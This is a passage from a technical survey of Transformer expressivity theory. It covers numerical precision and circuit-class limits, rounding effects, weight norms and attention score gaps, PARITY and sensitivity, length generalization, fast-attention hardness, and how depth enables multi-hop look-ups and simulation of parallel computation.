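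To deal with them, Li and colleagues treat the running total as the state of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. Each representable number is a state, and adding the next number in the sum moves the automaton from one state to another. Rounded addition preserves order, which means that if x is at least x′, then x + y rounded is at least x′ + y rounded.

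The running total therefore can never cycle. Suppose adding a list of numbers raises the total from x to something larger. Adding the same list again starts from a higher total, so it must end at least as high as before and cannot return to x. Repeating the list therefore makes the total rise until it settles. The same argument applies if the list lowers the total.

An automaton that checks parity has a cycle, because each 1 switches it between "even" and "odd". Automata without such cycles are called counter-free, and a classical result shows that AC0 circuits can simulate them. The circuit's depth depends on the number of states, which is constant here because the number of bits is constant.

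AC0 circuits cannot compute parity or majority, and on parity they do little better than guessing. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses a bound showing that an AC0 circuit of polynomial size computes parity correctly on at most a fraction ½ + ε of N-bit strings, where ε shrinks almost as fast as 2^(−N).

This limit is strong because it allows for so much width. Each token's vector could have a separate coordinate for each of the N inputs, and the Transformer still could not compute their parity. Li and colleagues also prove the converse, that Transformers with polynomial width can compute everything in AC0 with constant precision and everything in TC0 with O(log N) bits. The converse is less informative, because at that width one vector can hold the whole input.

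Real models use a fixed number of bits, so strictly speaking the AC0 limit applies to them. But Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this number may be large compared with log N. A 32-bit floating-point number stores 23 mantissa bits, so a running total in that format can count in steps of one up to 16,777,216. Log precision is therefore the more realistic description of a model that keeps its sums in 32 bits and has a context of a million tokens.

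### The value of a single bit

Circuit classes are too coarse to show whether a model loses anything when it goes from eight bits to seven. Engineers face this kind of choice when they quantise a model, which means storing its numbers, and sometimes doing its arithmetic, with fewer bits. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) shows that, for every p, a one-layer softmax Transformer with p-bit fixed-point numbers, but not one with p − 1 bits, can check whether two strings of 2p − 1 bits are equal. Comparing 15-bit strings, for example, requires at least eight-bit numbers.

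The theorem is about a layer with one head whose value vector has a single coordinate. The first string, y, must be no larger than the second, z, when both are read as binary numbers. The input also repeats the first bit of each string and includes some constant tokens.

In the proof that p − 1 bits are too few, Alice holds y and Bob holds z. The head computes two sums, the numerator and the denominator of its weighted average. Alice's tokens come first, and the network adds from left to right, rounding to its precision after each step. Alice can therefore send Bob both running totals after her last token, and he continues exactly as the network would. With p-bit numbers, her message has 2p bits.

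Bob needs a different message for every possible y. If two strings y < y′ gave the same message and Bob held y′, he would have to answer "different" for y and "equal" for y′ from the same message. The message therefore needs at least 2p − 1 bits, and two numbers of p − 1 bits provide only 2p − 2. Because Bob continues from Alice's totals, this bound has no unspecified constant factor, unlike the one for induction heads, and can be accurate to one bit.

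The construction for p bits uses the numerator to compare the first p bits of the strings and the denominator to compare the last p − 1. For p = 4, integers run from −7 to 7 and the strings have seven bits. If y is 1011010, its first four bits are 11 in decimal and its last three are 2.

The numerator is the first part of y, minus the first part of z, plus 1. The denominator is the last part of y with every bit flipped, plus the last part of z. Flipping 010 gives 101, which is 5. The possible outcomes are as follows:

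| z | Numerator | Denominator | Head returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1011010 (equal to y) | 11 − 11 + 1 = 1 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1/7, which rounds to ⅛ |
| 1011011 (differs in the last part) | 11 − 11 + 1 = 1 | 5 + 3 = 8, which overflows to infinity | 0 |
| 1100010 (differs in the first part) | 11 − 12 + 1 = 0 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0 |

If the last parts are equal, the denominator is 7, because a string and its flipped copy add up to 111 in binary. If only the last parts differ, z has the larger one, so the denominator is more than 7 and overflows. If the first parts differ, z again has the larger one, so the numerator is zero or negative. An MLP with two hidden units can then check whether the head returned exactly ⅛.

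The repeated bits and constant tokens keep the numerator in range. The number 11 is too large for this format, so the network starts at −7 and adds the leading bit of y, worth 8, as two tokens worth 4 each. As the network reads y, the running total goes −7, −3, 1, 1, 3, 4. The network then subtracts the leading bit of z in two steps, adds 7, subtracts the remaining bits and adds 1, taking the total through 0, −4, 3, 3, 1, 0, 1. If the network added the bits of y before the −7, the total would reach 8 and overflow.

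Another complication is that every token in the numerator also adds its attention weight to the denominator. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the tokens from the first parts very small weights and scale up their values to compensate. These small weights then disappear when the network rounds the denominator.

Whether the one-bit threshold is exact depends on how one counts bits. In this version of fixed point, a number has p − 1 digits and the point can be anywhere among them, which Chakrabarti and colleagues note gives the format more representational power. The 2p bits in Alice's message include neither the position of the point, which would take about log₂ p more bits for each number, nor a code for infinity, so the threshold does not count this information.

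Without the repeated bits and extra constants, their threshold is slightly less sharp. For strings of 2p − 3 bits, p bits of precision are enough and p − 2 are too few, but the case of p − 1 is open. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that dividing the strings into H(m + 1) parts and comparing these in parallel extends the tradeoff to more heads and larger value vectors.

The result does not extend to two layers. In the first layer, each token of z can attend to the matching bit of y and record whether the two differ. In the second, the last token can check whether any difference was recorded. This takes only O(log N) bits of precision, whereas a single small head needs precision that grows in proportion to the length of the strings.

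### When the order of addition matters

Addition is associative in ordinary arithmetic, meaning that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), but not when a computer rounds after each step. In the eight-bit floating-point format, adding 1 repeatedly works until the total reaches 16. The next total, 17, is halfway between the representable numbers 16 and 18, and the usual rules round it down to 16. The sum of 32 ones is therefore 16 if the computer adds them one at a time, but 32 if it adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. In the common 16-bit format, which has ten mantissa bits, the total stops growing at 2,048, which was GPT-3's context length.

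Overflow also breaks associativity, as *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) notes. This can give a network abilities that its equations do not show. In the fixed-point format with a maximum of 15.875, suppose a head or a matrix multiplication computes

(x + 15.875) − 15.875

and keeps overflowing results at the maximum. For x = −3, the result is −3. For x = 3, the first sum stays at 15.875 and the result is 0. The expression returns x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, which is the ReLU function with its signs reversed. On paper, however, it is only an addition followed by a subtraction. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* points out that this kind of arithmetic lets a Transformer compute nonlinear functions in parts that are supposed to be linear.

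Rounding can also reveal the order of the tokens. In the floating-point format, adding 16 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 16, while 1 + 1 + 16 gives 18. A head can therefore return different results when the same tokens are reordered, even if the model is given no information about positions. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) addresses this problem in Transformers that read graphs by sorting the numbers by size before adding them, since the answer should not depend on the order in which the vertices are listed.

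The limits on Transformers depend on these choices too. Merrill and Sabharwal, like Chiang, add all the numbers exactly and round once at the end. Li and colleagues object that real computers round after each addition, and that the earlier proofs rely on the associativity of exact addition. Their own model isn't fully realistic either, because it adds numbers in a single chain. They leave sums that branch like a tree to future work.

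| Result | Bits per number | When the network rounds a sum | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | constant | after every addition | AC0 |
| Li and colleagues | O(log N), fixed point | after every addition | TC0 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | O(log N), floating point | once, at the end | TC0 |
| Chiang | any fixed power of N, floating point | once, at the end | TC0 |

"Constant precision" can mean two different things. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* describes a fixed-precision model that rounds every value except the sums inside attention. This model can run any program in C-RASP, a simple language whose programs count tokens and compare the counts, so it can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s. The constant-precision model of Li and colleagues cannot do this. The extra power comes from the exact sums, but a description of the model might mention only that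 it stores a constant number of bits.

Chiang proposes to avoid the problem by limiting the error of the final output instead of specifying how to round each step. Suppose a softmax Transformer that computes with exact real numbers gives a positive output for "yes" and a negative output for "no". If its output is always at least 2^(−q) away from zero, where q is some fixed power of N, then the task is in TC0. An exact Transformer could therefore solve a task outside TC0 only if some of its outputs were closer to zero than this. The result does not depend on the number format, but it does not describe what a particular computer calculates when its rounding errors are large.

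### Open questions about floating point

Li and colleagues could not determine whether TC0 still contains all Transformers with O(log N) bits if they use floating point and round after every addition. The question is open even when the exponent has only a constant number of bits. Their AC0 argument does not help because the number of possible running totals now grows with N, and so does the circuit's depth. In fixed point, addition is exact until the total reaches the largest or smallest representable number, so the running total behaves like a walk along a line with a wall at each end. Li and colleagues adapted an earlier algorithm for such walks. This method does not work in floating point, where the size of the rounding error changes with the running total. Chiang's proof does not settle the question because it assumes exact sums.

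The equality threshold is also less precise in floating point. Chakrabarti and colleagues again find an exact threshold for linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the division by a total. Comparing strings of p bits is possible with p bits of precision but not with p − 1. The strings are about half as long as before because Alice now sends only one sum.

For softmax attention, the lower and upper bounds on precision don't match. To compare strings of 2p − 1 bits, p − 1 bits of precision are too few and about p + log₂ p + 2 are enough. With p = 16, the strings have 31 bits and the required precision is between 16 and 22 bits. Softmax is difficult to handle because it raises e to the power of a score that already has its own exponent, so the results easily become too large for the format. Both floating-point constructions also need a more permissive input encoding, in which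 a single token can contain a whole group of bits from one of the strings.

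## Why does the size of the weights matter?

A 16-bit floating-point number can be as large as 65,504, so a limit on precision hardly restricts the size of the weights. Theorists measure weight size separately because a softmax head needs large entries in Q and K to pick out a single token, and longer contexts require larger entries.

### The score gap

Suppose the intended token's score is higher by g than the scores of the N − 1 other tokens, which all tie. Softmax gives the intended token the weight

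1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−g))

This is at least 1 − ε if (N − 1)e^(−g) is at most ε/(1 − ε), which means

g ≥ ln((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) ≈ ln(N(1 − ε)/ε)

For N = 128,000 and ε = 0.01, the gap must be at least ln(12,672,000), or about 16.4. For N = 1,048,576 and the same ε, it must be at least about 18.5. The required gap grows only like log N, but the weights of a head limit how large its gap can be, so with fixed weights its attention spreads out once the context is long enough.

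When the other scores don't tie, a smaller gap between the two highest scores can be enough. In the fetching layer with ±1 addresses, 17 coordinates distinguish 131,072 tokens, and only 17 of them have the second-highest score. The rest score much lower, so a gap of 7.4 gives the intended token 99% of the attention, but the highest and lowest scores are then 126 apart. With 128,000 tokens, giving the intended token 99% always requires some token to score at least 16.4 below it, because if all the others were closer, together they would get more than 1%.

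The norm of the weights limits how far apart the scores can be. If no token's vector is longer than R, every score has absolute value at most ‖QᵀK‖R², where ‖QᵀK‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix QᵀK can stretch a vector. The scores therefore span at most 2‖QᵀK‖R². With R = 1, a span of 16.4 requires a norm of at least 8.2. With vectors of length 64, which layer normalisation produces for D = 4,096, a norm of 0.002 can be enough. A limit on the weights therefore restricts attention only if the token vectors are limited too.

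### From hard attention to softmax

With hard attention, any positive score gap is enough, however small. To get nearly the same result from softmax, one has to multiply Q by a factor that raises the gap to the required size. For 128,000 tokens and 99% of the attention, the factors are:

| Gap in the hard-attention construction | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.4 |
| 1/log₂ N | 278 |
| 1/N | 2.1 million |
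| 1/N² | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |

Gaps that shrink like a power of N are common because they arise whenever a construction packs N positions or numbers into a few coordinates of limited size. The Match2 head, for example, places M numbers on a circle, and its gap before scaling is 1 − cos(2π/M), or about 20/M². If M is as large as N, its weights must grow like N² log N. Position vectors that contain j/N and (j/N)² have the same problem. Using j and j² keeps the gap constant but puts large numbers in the token vectors. The ±1 addresses avoid this by using log₂ N coordinates. A construction whose activations take only three values also keeps its scores well separated.

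Large weights have a large norm but need few bits of precision. Writing 2.7 × 10¹¹ as a whole number takes only 38 bits, so a theorem that allows O(log N) bits of precision permits weights that grow like any power of N. A limit on the norm would rule them out.

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) analyses a simple example of what happens when the weights are too small for the length of the context. The task, FIRST, is to report whether a string of bits starts with a 1. A special start token comes before the string, for N tokens in all. One attention head gives the first bit a score of c and every other token a score of 0. The head assigns a value of ½ to a 1 and −½ to any other token. The first bit gets e^c times as much attention as any other token, but the other N − 1 tokens together can match or outweigh it unless c is greater than ln(N − 1).

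A model trained on inputs of 10 tokens needs only c > 2.2, but inputs of 1,000 tokens require c > 6.9. With c = 2.2, the head is right on about 61% of random inputs of 1,000 tokens. Chiang and Cholak found a similar failure in Transformers trained on strings of length 10, which did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000.

Their remedy is to multiply all scores by ln N, so that the gap grows with the context. With this change, models trained on lengths from 10 to 300 all classified the strings of length 1,000 perfectly. It also helped a translation model trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens. The model's score on longer sentences rose from 11.4 to 12.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of agreement with human translations. The change made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths.

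When scores are multiplied by ln N, rounding can turn softmax into exact hard attention. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, consider a head that shifts its scores so that the highest is 0, then rounds every exponential of at most 2^(−p) to 0. If the gap between the highest score and the next highest is γ before the multiplication, the exponentials of all lower-scoring tokens are at most N^(−γ). They are all rounded to 0 once N reaches 2^(p/γ). For p = 16, that is 65,536 tokens if γ = 1 and 4.3 billion if γ = ½.

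### How much one token can change

The derivation of the score gap also works in reverse, as a limit on how much one token can influence the others. Suppose all scores lie between −A and A. No token can then get more attention than

e^A / (e^A + (N − 1)e^(−A)) ≤ e^(2A) / (N − 1)

For N = 128,000 and A = 1, this is 0.006%. With A = 8.2, the scores can differ by 16.4, so a token can get 99%, as before.

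Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, used this limit to prove that changing one input token changes a softmax Transformer's output at any other token by at most O(1/N), if the weights and the number of layers stay fixed. In the first layer, the changed token has an attention weight of at most e^(2A)/(N − 1), so every other token's vector moves by O(1/N). The MLP can magnify this movement only by a constant factor. In the next layer, the changed token's own vector may be very different, but its attention weight is again only O(1/N). The other tokens' vectors have each moved by O(1/N), so their average also moves by O(1/N). The same argument applies to every later layer. The constant in the final O(1/N) bound grows exponentially with A and with the number of layers.

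PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, is the worst case for such a model. Flipping any bit must flip the answer, but doing so changes the output by only O(1/N). If a Transformer outputs a positive number for "odd" and a negative number for "even", its outputs must therefore approach zero as the string gets longer. If it converts them into probabilities, these approach ½. The cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the model gives to the right answer, then approaches 1 bit per string, the same as for random guessing.

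The theorem doesn't rule out perfect accuracy, since a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 is still counted as correct. Hahn notes that proving comparably strong limits on the accuracy of softmax Transformers would settle a major open problem about circuits.

The limit also applies to FIRST, which Transformers learn easily. Changing the first bit changes the answer, so a model with fixed weights must become less confident on long strings. Attention scores that grow like ln N solve this problem because they let the head put most of its attention on the first bit. They don't help with PARITY, because all the bits matter equally and can't all get a large share of the attention.

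### A Transformer that computes PARITY

Chiang and Cholak built a Transformer with two layers, two heads and a model width of 9 that computes PARITY for strings of any length. Suppose the string has k ones and the N tokens are numbered from 0, beginning with the start token. Token i's vector includes i/N and a coordinate that is 1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

In the first layer, one head attends equally to all tokens, which gives each of them the average k/N. It also gives them 1/N, because exactly one token is the start token. Three hidden units then compute

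ReLU((k − i − 1)/N) − 2 ReLU((k − i)/N) + ReLU((k − i + 1)/N)

which is 1/N at position k and 0 everywhere else. The network has now marked position k and only has to find out whether that position is odd. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and the other more to even ones, and the start token subtracts the second result from the first. If the scores are c and −c and N is even, the difference is

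± 2 tanh(c) / N²

with a plus sign if k is odd and a minus sign if k is even. For odd N the formula is more complicated, but the sign is still right.

For example, the string 10110 has k = 3, and N = 6 with the start token. With c = 1, the first head gives position 3 a weight of 0.294 and the second gives it 0.040. Each head multiplies its weight by 1/6, and the difference between the results is 0.042. The network therefore outputs "odd" with probability 0.511. For N = 1,000, the difference is 0.0000015 and the probability is 0.5000004. Larger attention weights cannot increase the difference much, because tanh(c) is never more than 1. To keep the probability away from 1/2 as N grows, the network would have to multiply the difference by a weight that grows like N².

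Layer normalisation can magnify small differences without large weights. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that places the output s in a vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0) with D coordinates. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the first coordinate into √(D/2) or −√(D/2), depending on the sign of s, however small s was. Hahn's theorem assumes that each token's processing can magnify small differences by at most a constant factor, so it does not apply to this network.

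In practice, programmers add a small constant to the variance to prevent division by zero. With the usual value of 10⁻⁵, one layer normalisation can magnify a vector by a factor of at most about 316. With this limit, the theorem holds again. In Chiang and Cholak's experiments, the cross-entropy of this network rose towards 1 bit as the strings got longer.

Chiang and Cholak could not train a Transformer to compute PARITY, either with the same number of layers and heads as their own solution or with many other settings. Part of the reason is that their solution depends on very exact weights. For example, the weight that computes k/N should be 1. If it is 1.002 and a string has 500 ones, the network marks position 501 instead of 500 and gives the opposite answer.

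### Layer normalisation and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that any Transformer for PARITY has this problem on long inputs. They use average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings of length N. It is N for PARITY, about √N for majority and 1 for FIRST.

Their first theorem relates average sensitivity to two other quantities. The blowup is roughly the total factor by which layer normalisation magnifies vectors on the way through the network. The constant C measures the size of the weights and grows exponentially with the norms of the attention matrices QᵀK after the first layer. Apart from a small correction,

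C × (average squared blowup) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(N log N)

For FIRST and majority, the right-hand side does not grow with N. For PARITY it is √(N/log N), which increases about sevenfold between N = 100 and N = 10,000, so either the weights or the blowup must increase as inputs get longer. As predicted, among trained models that had learned PARITY at a given length, those with smaller weights had a larger blowup. Longer inputs required larger weights, a larger blowup, or both.

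The second theorem concerns small random changes to the weights of a Transformer that computes PARITY with outputs of 1 and −1. If the model is much wider than it is deep, a random change of any fixed size, however tiny, produces a mean squared change in the output of at least about 1 on sufficiently long inputs. This happens because most small changes to the weights destroy the large blowup that the network needs. For comparison, replacing the output with 0 on every string, which would remove all information about the answer, would also produce a mean squared change of 1.

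The training loss therefore has a very narrow valley around any solution for PARITY, and the valley narrows as the inputs get longer. Hahn and Rofin trained Transformers on inputs of length 4 to 30 and measured how much random changes to the weights affected them. For PARITY the effect grew steadily with length, while for less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. During training on 25-bit PARITY, the loss dropped to zero at the same moment as the effect of random weight changes suddenly increased.

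A chain of thought removes the difficulty. If the model writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each new answer depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. Models trained this way remained robust to changes in their weights even on inputs of about 300 bits.

Both theorems are about Transformers without future masking, and the second applies only in the limit of very long inputs. They also describe the shape of the loss rather than what happens during training. A narrow valley could plausibly cause a training method to miss a solution, but it doesn't prove that every method will.

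### Norms as a measure of capacity

The norm of the weights can also replace the number of units as a measure of a network's size. Peter Bartlett showed in 1998 that the size of the weights can matter more for learning than their number. He considered two-layer networks of sigmoid units, which respond like smooth steps, and assumed that the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most A. With n inputs and M training examples, the error rate on new examples exceeds an estimate made from the training examples by at most about A³√((log n)/M), ignoring some logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, so a wider network does not need more examples if A stays the same.

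Limiting the norm of a network's weights restricts what it can compute, even if it has infinitely many units. For example, if a network computes a function of one variable x with units of the form a ReLU(wx + b), the graph of each unit bends at a single point, where its slope changes by |aw|. The total change in the slope of the whole function is therefore at most the sum of all the |aw|, however many units there are. A network needs infinitely many units to compute x² exactly on the interval from 0 to 1, because the curve bends everywhere. But the slope only rises from 0 to 2, so the sum is 2. Telgarsky's sawtooth with k = 10 has 1,023 bends, and its slope changes by 2,048 at each of them, so the sum is at least about 2.1 million, and additional units cannot lower it. The curve x² therefore needs more units than the sawtooth but a much smaller norm.

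Edelman, Goel, Kakade and Zhang extended norm-based bounds to attention in 2022. They showed that a head with bounded norms can represent a function of a few tokens, and that the number of examples needed to learn it grows only logarithmically with the context length. They also found that Transformers can learn sparse parities, which depend on only a few of the input bits. This fits the sensitivity results, since the average sensitivity of a sparse parity is the number of bits it depends on.

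In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) study when a model that fits a task on short inputs will also solve it on longer ones. For each context length n, their idealised learner considers Transformers of any width that give the right answers on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. It chooses one with a low total penalty, which combines the number of layers and heads, the precision, the norms of the weight matrices, the ranks of the value matrices and the strength of attention between distant positions.

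Infinitely many Transformers can have a complexity below any limit, because they can have any width. But a Transformer's output depends only on certain products of its vectors and matrices, such as the attention score from one kind of token to another. The number of these products does not depend on the width. Limiting the complexity leaves only finitely many different algorithms, and increasingly long inputs eventually rule out the wrong ones.

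Huang and colleagues proved that this learner succeeds exactly when a single idealised Transformer whose position information is either periodic or limited to nearby tokens can do the task at every length. Their theorem guarantees that some training length is enough but does not specify that length.

### How long the training inputs must be

Izzo and colleagues gave the first numerical bounds on that length for Transformers. Suppose two models agree to within ε on all inputs of up to N tokens. How large must N be to guarantee that they nearly agree on inputs of every length? For two-layer softmax models with infinite precision, they proved that it is enough for N to be about

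(C/ε)^max(1/γ, 3)

Here γ measures how clearly the first layer distinguishes nearby positions. C is a complexity measure that grows exponentially with the norms of the first layer's weights and of the second layer's attention matrix, but only polynomially with the other norms.

Izzo and colleagues say that the exponential dependence on first-layer norms is unavoidable, because the output of softmax can change that quickly. Suppose a head gives rare tokens a score 8 higher than all the others. If a fraction μ of the tokens are rare, together they get the share

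μe⁸ / (μe⁸ + 1 − μ)

of the attention. When one token in 2,000 is rare, they already get 60%. In inputs of exactly 100 tokens, the share is either 0 or at least 97%, because μ cannot lie between 0 and 1/100. Two models could agree on all these inputs and still treat a share of 60% differently.

The proof replaces each long input with a short one that has nearly the same token proportions and local arrangements. If both models respond to the short input almost as they do to the long one, agreement on short inputs implies agreement on long ones. Larger weights make the models respond to smaller differences in the proportions, so the replacement has to be longer.

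For one-layer models with p bits of precision, the required length is the larger of two terms. The first is 2^(p/γ), where γ is now the score gap. Beyond this length, softmax acts as hard attention. The second grows with the square of the weight norms and with powers of the number of different tokens and the period of the position vectors. Izzo and colleagues tested the effect of the norms by training models to compute sin(ωr), where r depends on the proportions of two kinds of token. A larger ω requires larger weights. As the test inputs got longer, the error levelled off at a value that was higher for larger ω and lower for longer training inputs.

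These bounds give sufficient training lengths, so a model with large weights may generalise from much shorter inputs. Izzo and colleagues don't know whether the exponential dependence on 1/γ reflects real models or only their proof method.

### Large entries and running time

An attention head computes N² scores for N tokens, which is about 16 billion scores for 128,000 tokens. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, Alman and Song (2023) ask when a computer can approximate the head's output without computing each score separately. They let the head dimension m grow like log N and write B for the largest absolute value of any entry in the queries, keys and values. They divide the scores by m, so no score is larger than B².

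The answer changes abruptly when B is of order √(log N). If B grows more slowly than √(log N), their algorithm takes only N^(1+o(1)) steps, and its error can be as small as any chosen power of 1/N. If B is a large enough constant times √(log N), getting the error down to some power of 1/N takes close to N² steps. This second result assumed the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted SETH in October 2026, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts. According to *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026), the result also follows directly from a separate conjecture about finding perpendicular vectors, so the refutation does not affect it.

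The fast algorithm replaces the exponential with a polynomial. A crude version for m = 2 approximates e^x by 1 + x + x²/2, where x = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ is the score. Multiplying out gives

1 + q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + ½q₁²k₁² + q₁q₂k₁k₂ + ½q₂²k₂²

Each of the six terms is the product of a factor that depends only on the query and a factor that depends only on the key. The computer can therefore multiply the key factors by the values, sum the results over all tokens once, and reuse the six totals for every query. For 128,000 tokens, it computes about 1.5 million of these factors instead of 16 billion scores.

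Larger scores require a polynomial of higher degree, with more terms. As long as B² grows more slowly than log N, the number of terms stays below every fixed power of N. When B² is of order log N, the number of terms can grow like a power of N, and the advantage disappears.

This threshold matches the one for sharp attention. Scores between −B² and B² differ by at most 2B², so giving one of 128,000 tokens 99% of the attention requires 2B² ≥ 16.4, or B of at least 2.9. In general, the required B is of order √(log N). No token can get more than e^(2B²)/(N − 1) of the attention, and below Alman and Song's threshold this bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/N as N grows. Their fast algorithm therefore covers only heads that spread their attention over many tokens. *Support Basis*, by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, reports that the entries in real models are rarely small enough for this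 algorithm.

The hardness proof uses the problem of finding a nearly closest pair between two sets of N binary vectors. Alman and Song turn one set into queries and the other into keys, so that the closest pairs have the highest scores. A fast attention algorithm would then find close pairs faster than SETH allows. Their proof works only if the algorithm's error is below some fixed power of 1/N.

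*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) extended the result to much rougher approximations, again assuming SETH. The proof adds dummy keys that score lower than close pairs but higher than distant ones, and gives the dummies value 0 and the real keys value 1. If a query has a close partner, that partner's key outweighs all the dummies and the output is near 1. Otherwise the output is near 0. Any algorithm whose error is always below ½ can distinguish these cases, while always answering ½ achieves an error of ½ without looking at the input.

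The proof also applies to algorithms that spend a long time preparing the keys before the first query arrives. But it concerns worst-case inputs, so a faster method can still work well if it exploits some regularity in the inputs a model actually receives.

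## What does extra depth make possible?

A single layer needs a representation size of order N for the induction heads task, while two small layers are enough. The second layer helps because its queries can depend on the first layer's output. Each layer is one round in which attention can bring every token information from the others, and the depth L is the number of rounds.

Extra depth lets a Transformer follow longer chains of look-ups, in which each look-up depends on the result of the one before. The obvious method uses one layer per look-up. But the model can often process different parts of the chain in parallel, and the number of layers needed then grows only logarithmically with the chain's length. Long distances between tokens don't require extra layers, since a token can attend to any other token in a single layer.

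### Four hops in four layers

Sanford and colleagues introduced the k-hop induction heads task, which repeats the induction heads step k times. Each step, or hop, goes from a token to the token just after the previous occurrence of the same symbol. The model must output the symbol reached after k hops, or a blank if the chain ends sooner.

In the string d e c d b c a b a, the hops start from the last token, an a. The previous a is token 7, so the first hop leads to token 8, which is b. The previous b is token 5, so the second hop leads to token 6, which is c. The third hop leads to the d at token 4 and the fourth to the e at token 2, so the answer for k = 4 is e.

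The first two layers carry out the induction heads step at every token, and each token stores the position and symbol it finds. Every token now has a pointer that covers one hop. In the third layer, each token looks up the token it points to and copies that token's pointer, which gives it a pointer covering two hops. The fourth layer does the same again and covers four:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
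| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b | a |
| Pointer after layer 2 (1 hop) | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | – | 6 | 8 |
| Pointer after layer 3 (2 hops) | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Pointer after layer 4 (4 hops) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |

With L layers, the pointers cover 2^(L−2) hops, so 1,024 hops take 12 layers. If k is not a power of two, each token also keeps a second pointer, which it extends in the layers that correspond to a 1 in the binary form of k. The whole task then takes ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2 layers. (Sanford and colleagues round the logarithm down, which makes no difference for powers of two. For other values of k, their doubling step falls one layer short.)

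A pointer is a number between 1 and N, so one head per layer, a constant embedding dimension and O(log N) bits of precision are enough. The weights have to be large because the heads look up positions that lie on a circle, as the numbers in Match2 do, and the score gap shrinks like 1/N². If the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture about parallel algorithms is true, no efficient Transformer can solve the task with fewer than order log k layers when k grows like a power of N up to √N.

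Recurrent networks can't use this shortcut. Sanford and colleagues proved, without any conjecture, that a recurrent network for this task needs either k layers or a memory of order N/k⁶ bits in each layer. Their proof divides the input into k blocks and puts one hop of the chain in each. The chain runs backward through the input, but the network reads forward. So each layer can resolve only one more hop unless its memory can hold much of a block. The memory bound weakens quickly as k grows. For N = 1,048,576, ignoring constants, it is 256 bits at k = 4 and about one bit at k = 10.

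### Tokens as machines

The same idea of parallel work connects Transformers to massively parallel computation (MPC), a model of large distributed systems. MPC spreads the N words of input over many machines, each with a memory of only s = O(N^δ) words, where δ is a constant below 1. In each round, every machine can do any computation on its own memory and then send messages to any machines, but no machine may send or receive more than s words. Theorists measure an algorithm by the number of rounds it takes, R.

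Sanford and colleagues proved that a Transformer can simulate any such algorithm with

L = R + 1,  m = O(N^(4δ) log N),  H = O(log log N)

as long as there are no more machines than tokens. (Otherwise the input needs padding.) Each token plays the part of one machine. The first layer gathers the input onto the first N/s tokens, each of the next R − 1 layers carries out a round, and the last layer distributes the output. Under the communication-style convention, the machines' own computations cost nothing.

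Delivering the messages is harder because a token has no advance information about which tokens will send it something, and a head returns only an average. The construction reverses the roles of keys and queries in sparse averaging, so that each sender's key encodes the list of its recipients and each token's query encodes its own address. A recipient therefore attends equally to all its senders and receives the average of their vectors.

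To recover the separate messages from this average, each sender writes several copies of every message into different slots of its vector. A fixed scheme determines the slots from the sender and the recipient. Each used slot also has a flag of 1. Suppose token 1 sends the number 7 to token 2, using slots 1 and 3, and token 3 sends it the number 5, using slots 3 and 4:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
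| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 sends | 7, flag 1 | 0, flag 0 | 7, flag 1 | 0, flag 0 |
| Token 3 sends | 0, flag 0 | 0, flag 0 | 5, flag 1 | 5, flag 1 |
| Token 2 receives | 3.5, flag ½ | 0, flag 0 | 6, flag 1 | 2.5, flag ½ |

The smallest nonzero flag is ½, which means there were two senders. Token 2 therefore doubles the contents of the slots with that flag and recovers 7 and 5. Slot 3's larger flag means that two messages collided there, so token 2 does not use it. Each slot also contains the identities of the sender and the recipient, so token 2 can discard messages meant for others.

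The fourth power in m comes from the number of slots. A token can have s senders, and each sender's vector can contain s messages, so up to s² messages may overlap in the average. To give each message its own slot, whichever messages are sent, the scheme needs on the order of s⁴ log N slots. Long messages need separate heads, but only a few, because a machine that can send at most s words can't send many long messages. Three heads handle lengths up to about 8,000 words.

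The theorem becomes trivial at δ = ¼, and at much smaller δ for realistic lengths. With the constants in the proof and messages of a single word, m exceeds N = 1,048,576 as soon as each machine can handle six messages per round. *Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the ¼ limit in a later version of the theorem. For a memory of N^ε words, with any ε below 1, a Transformer with O(R) layers needs Hm of order N^(ε+δ), where δ can now be arbitrarily small.

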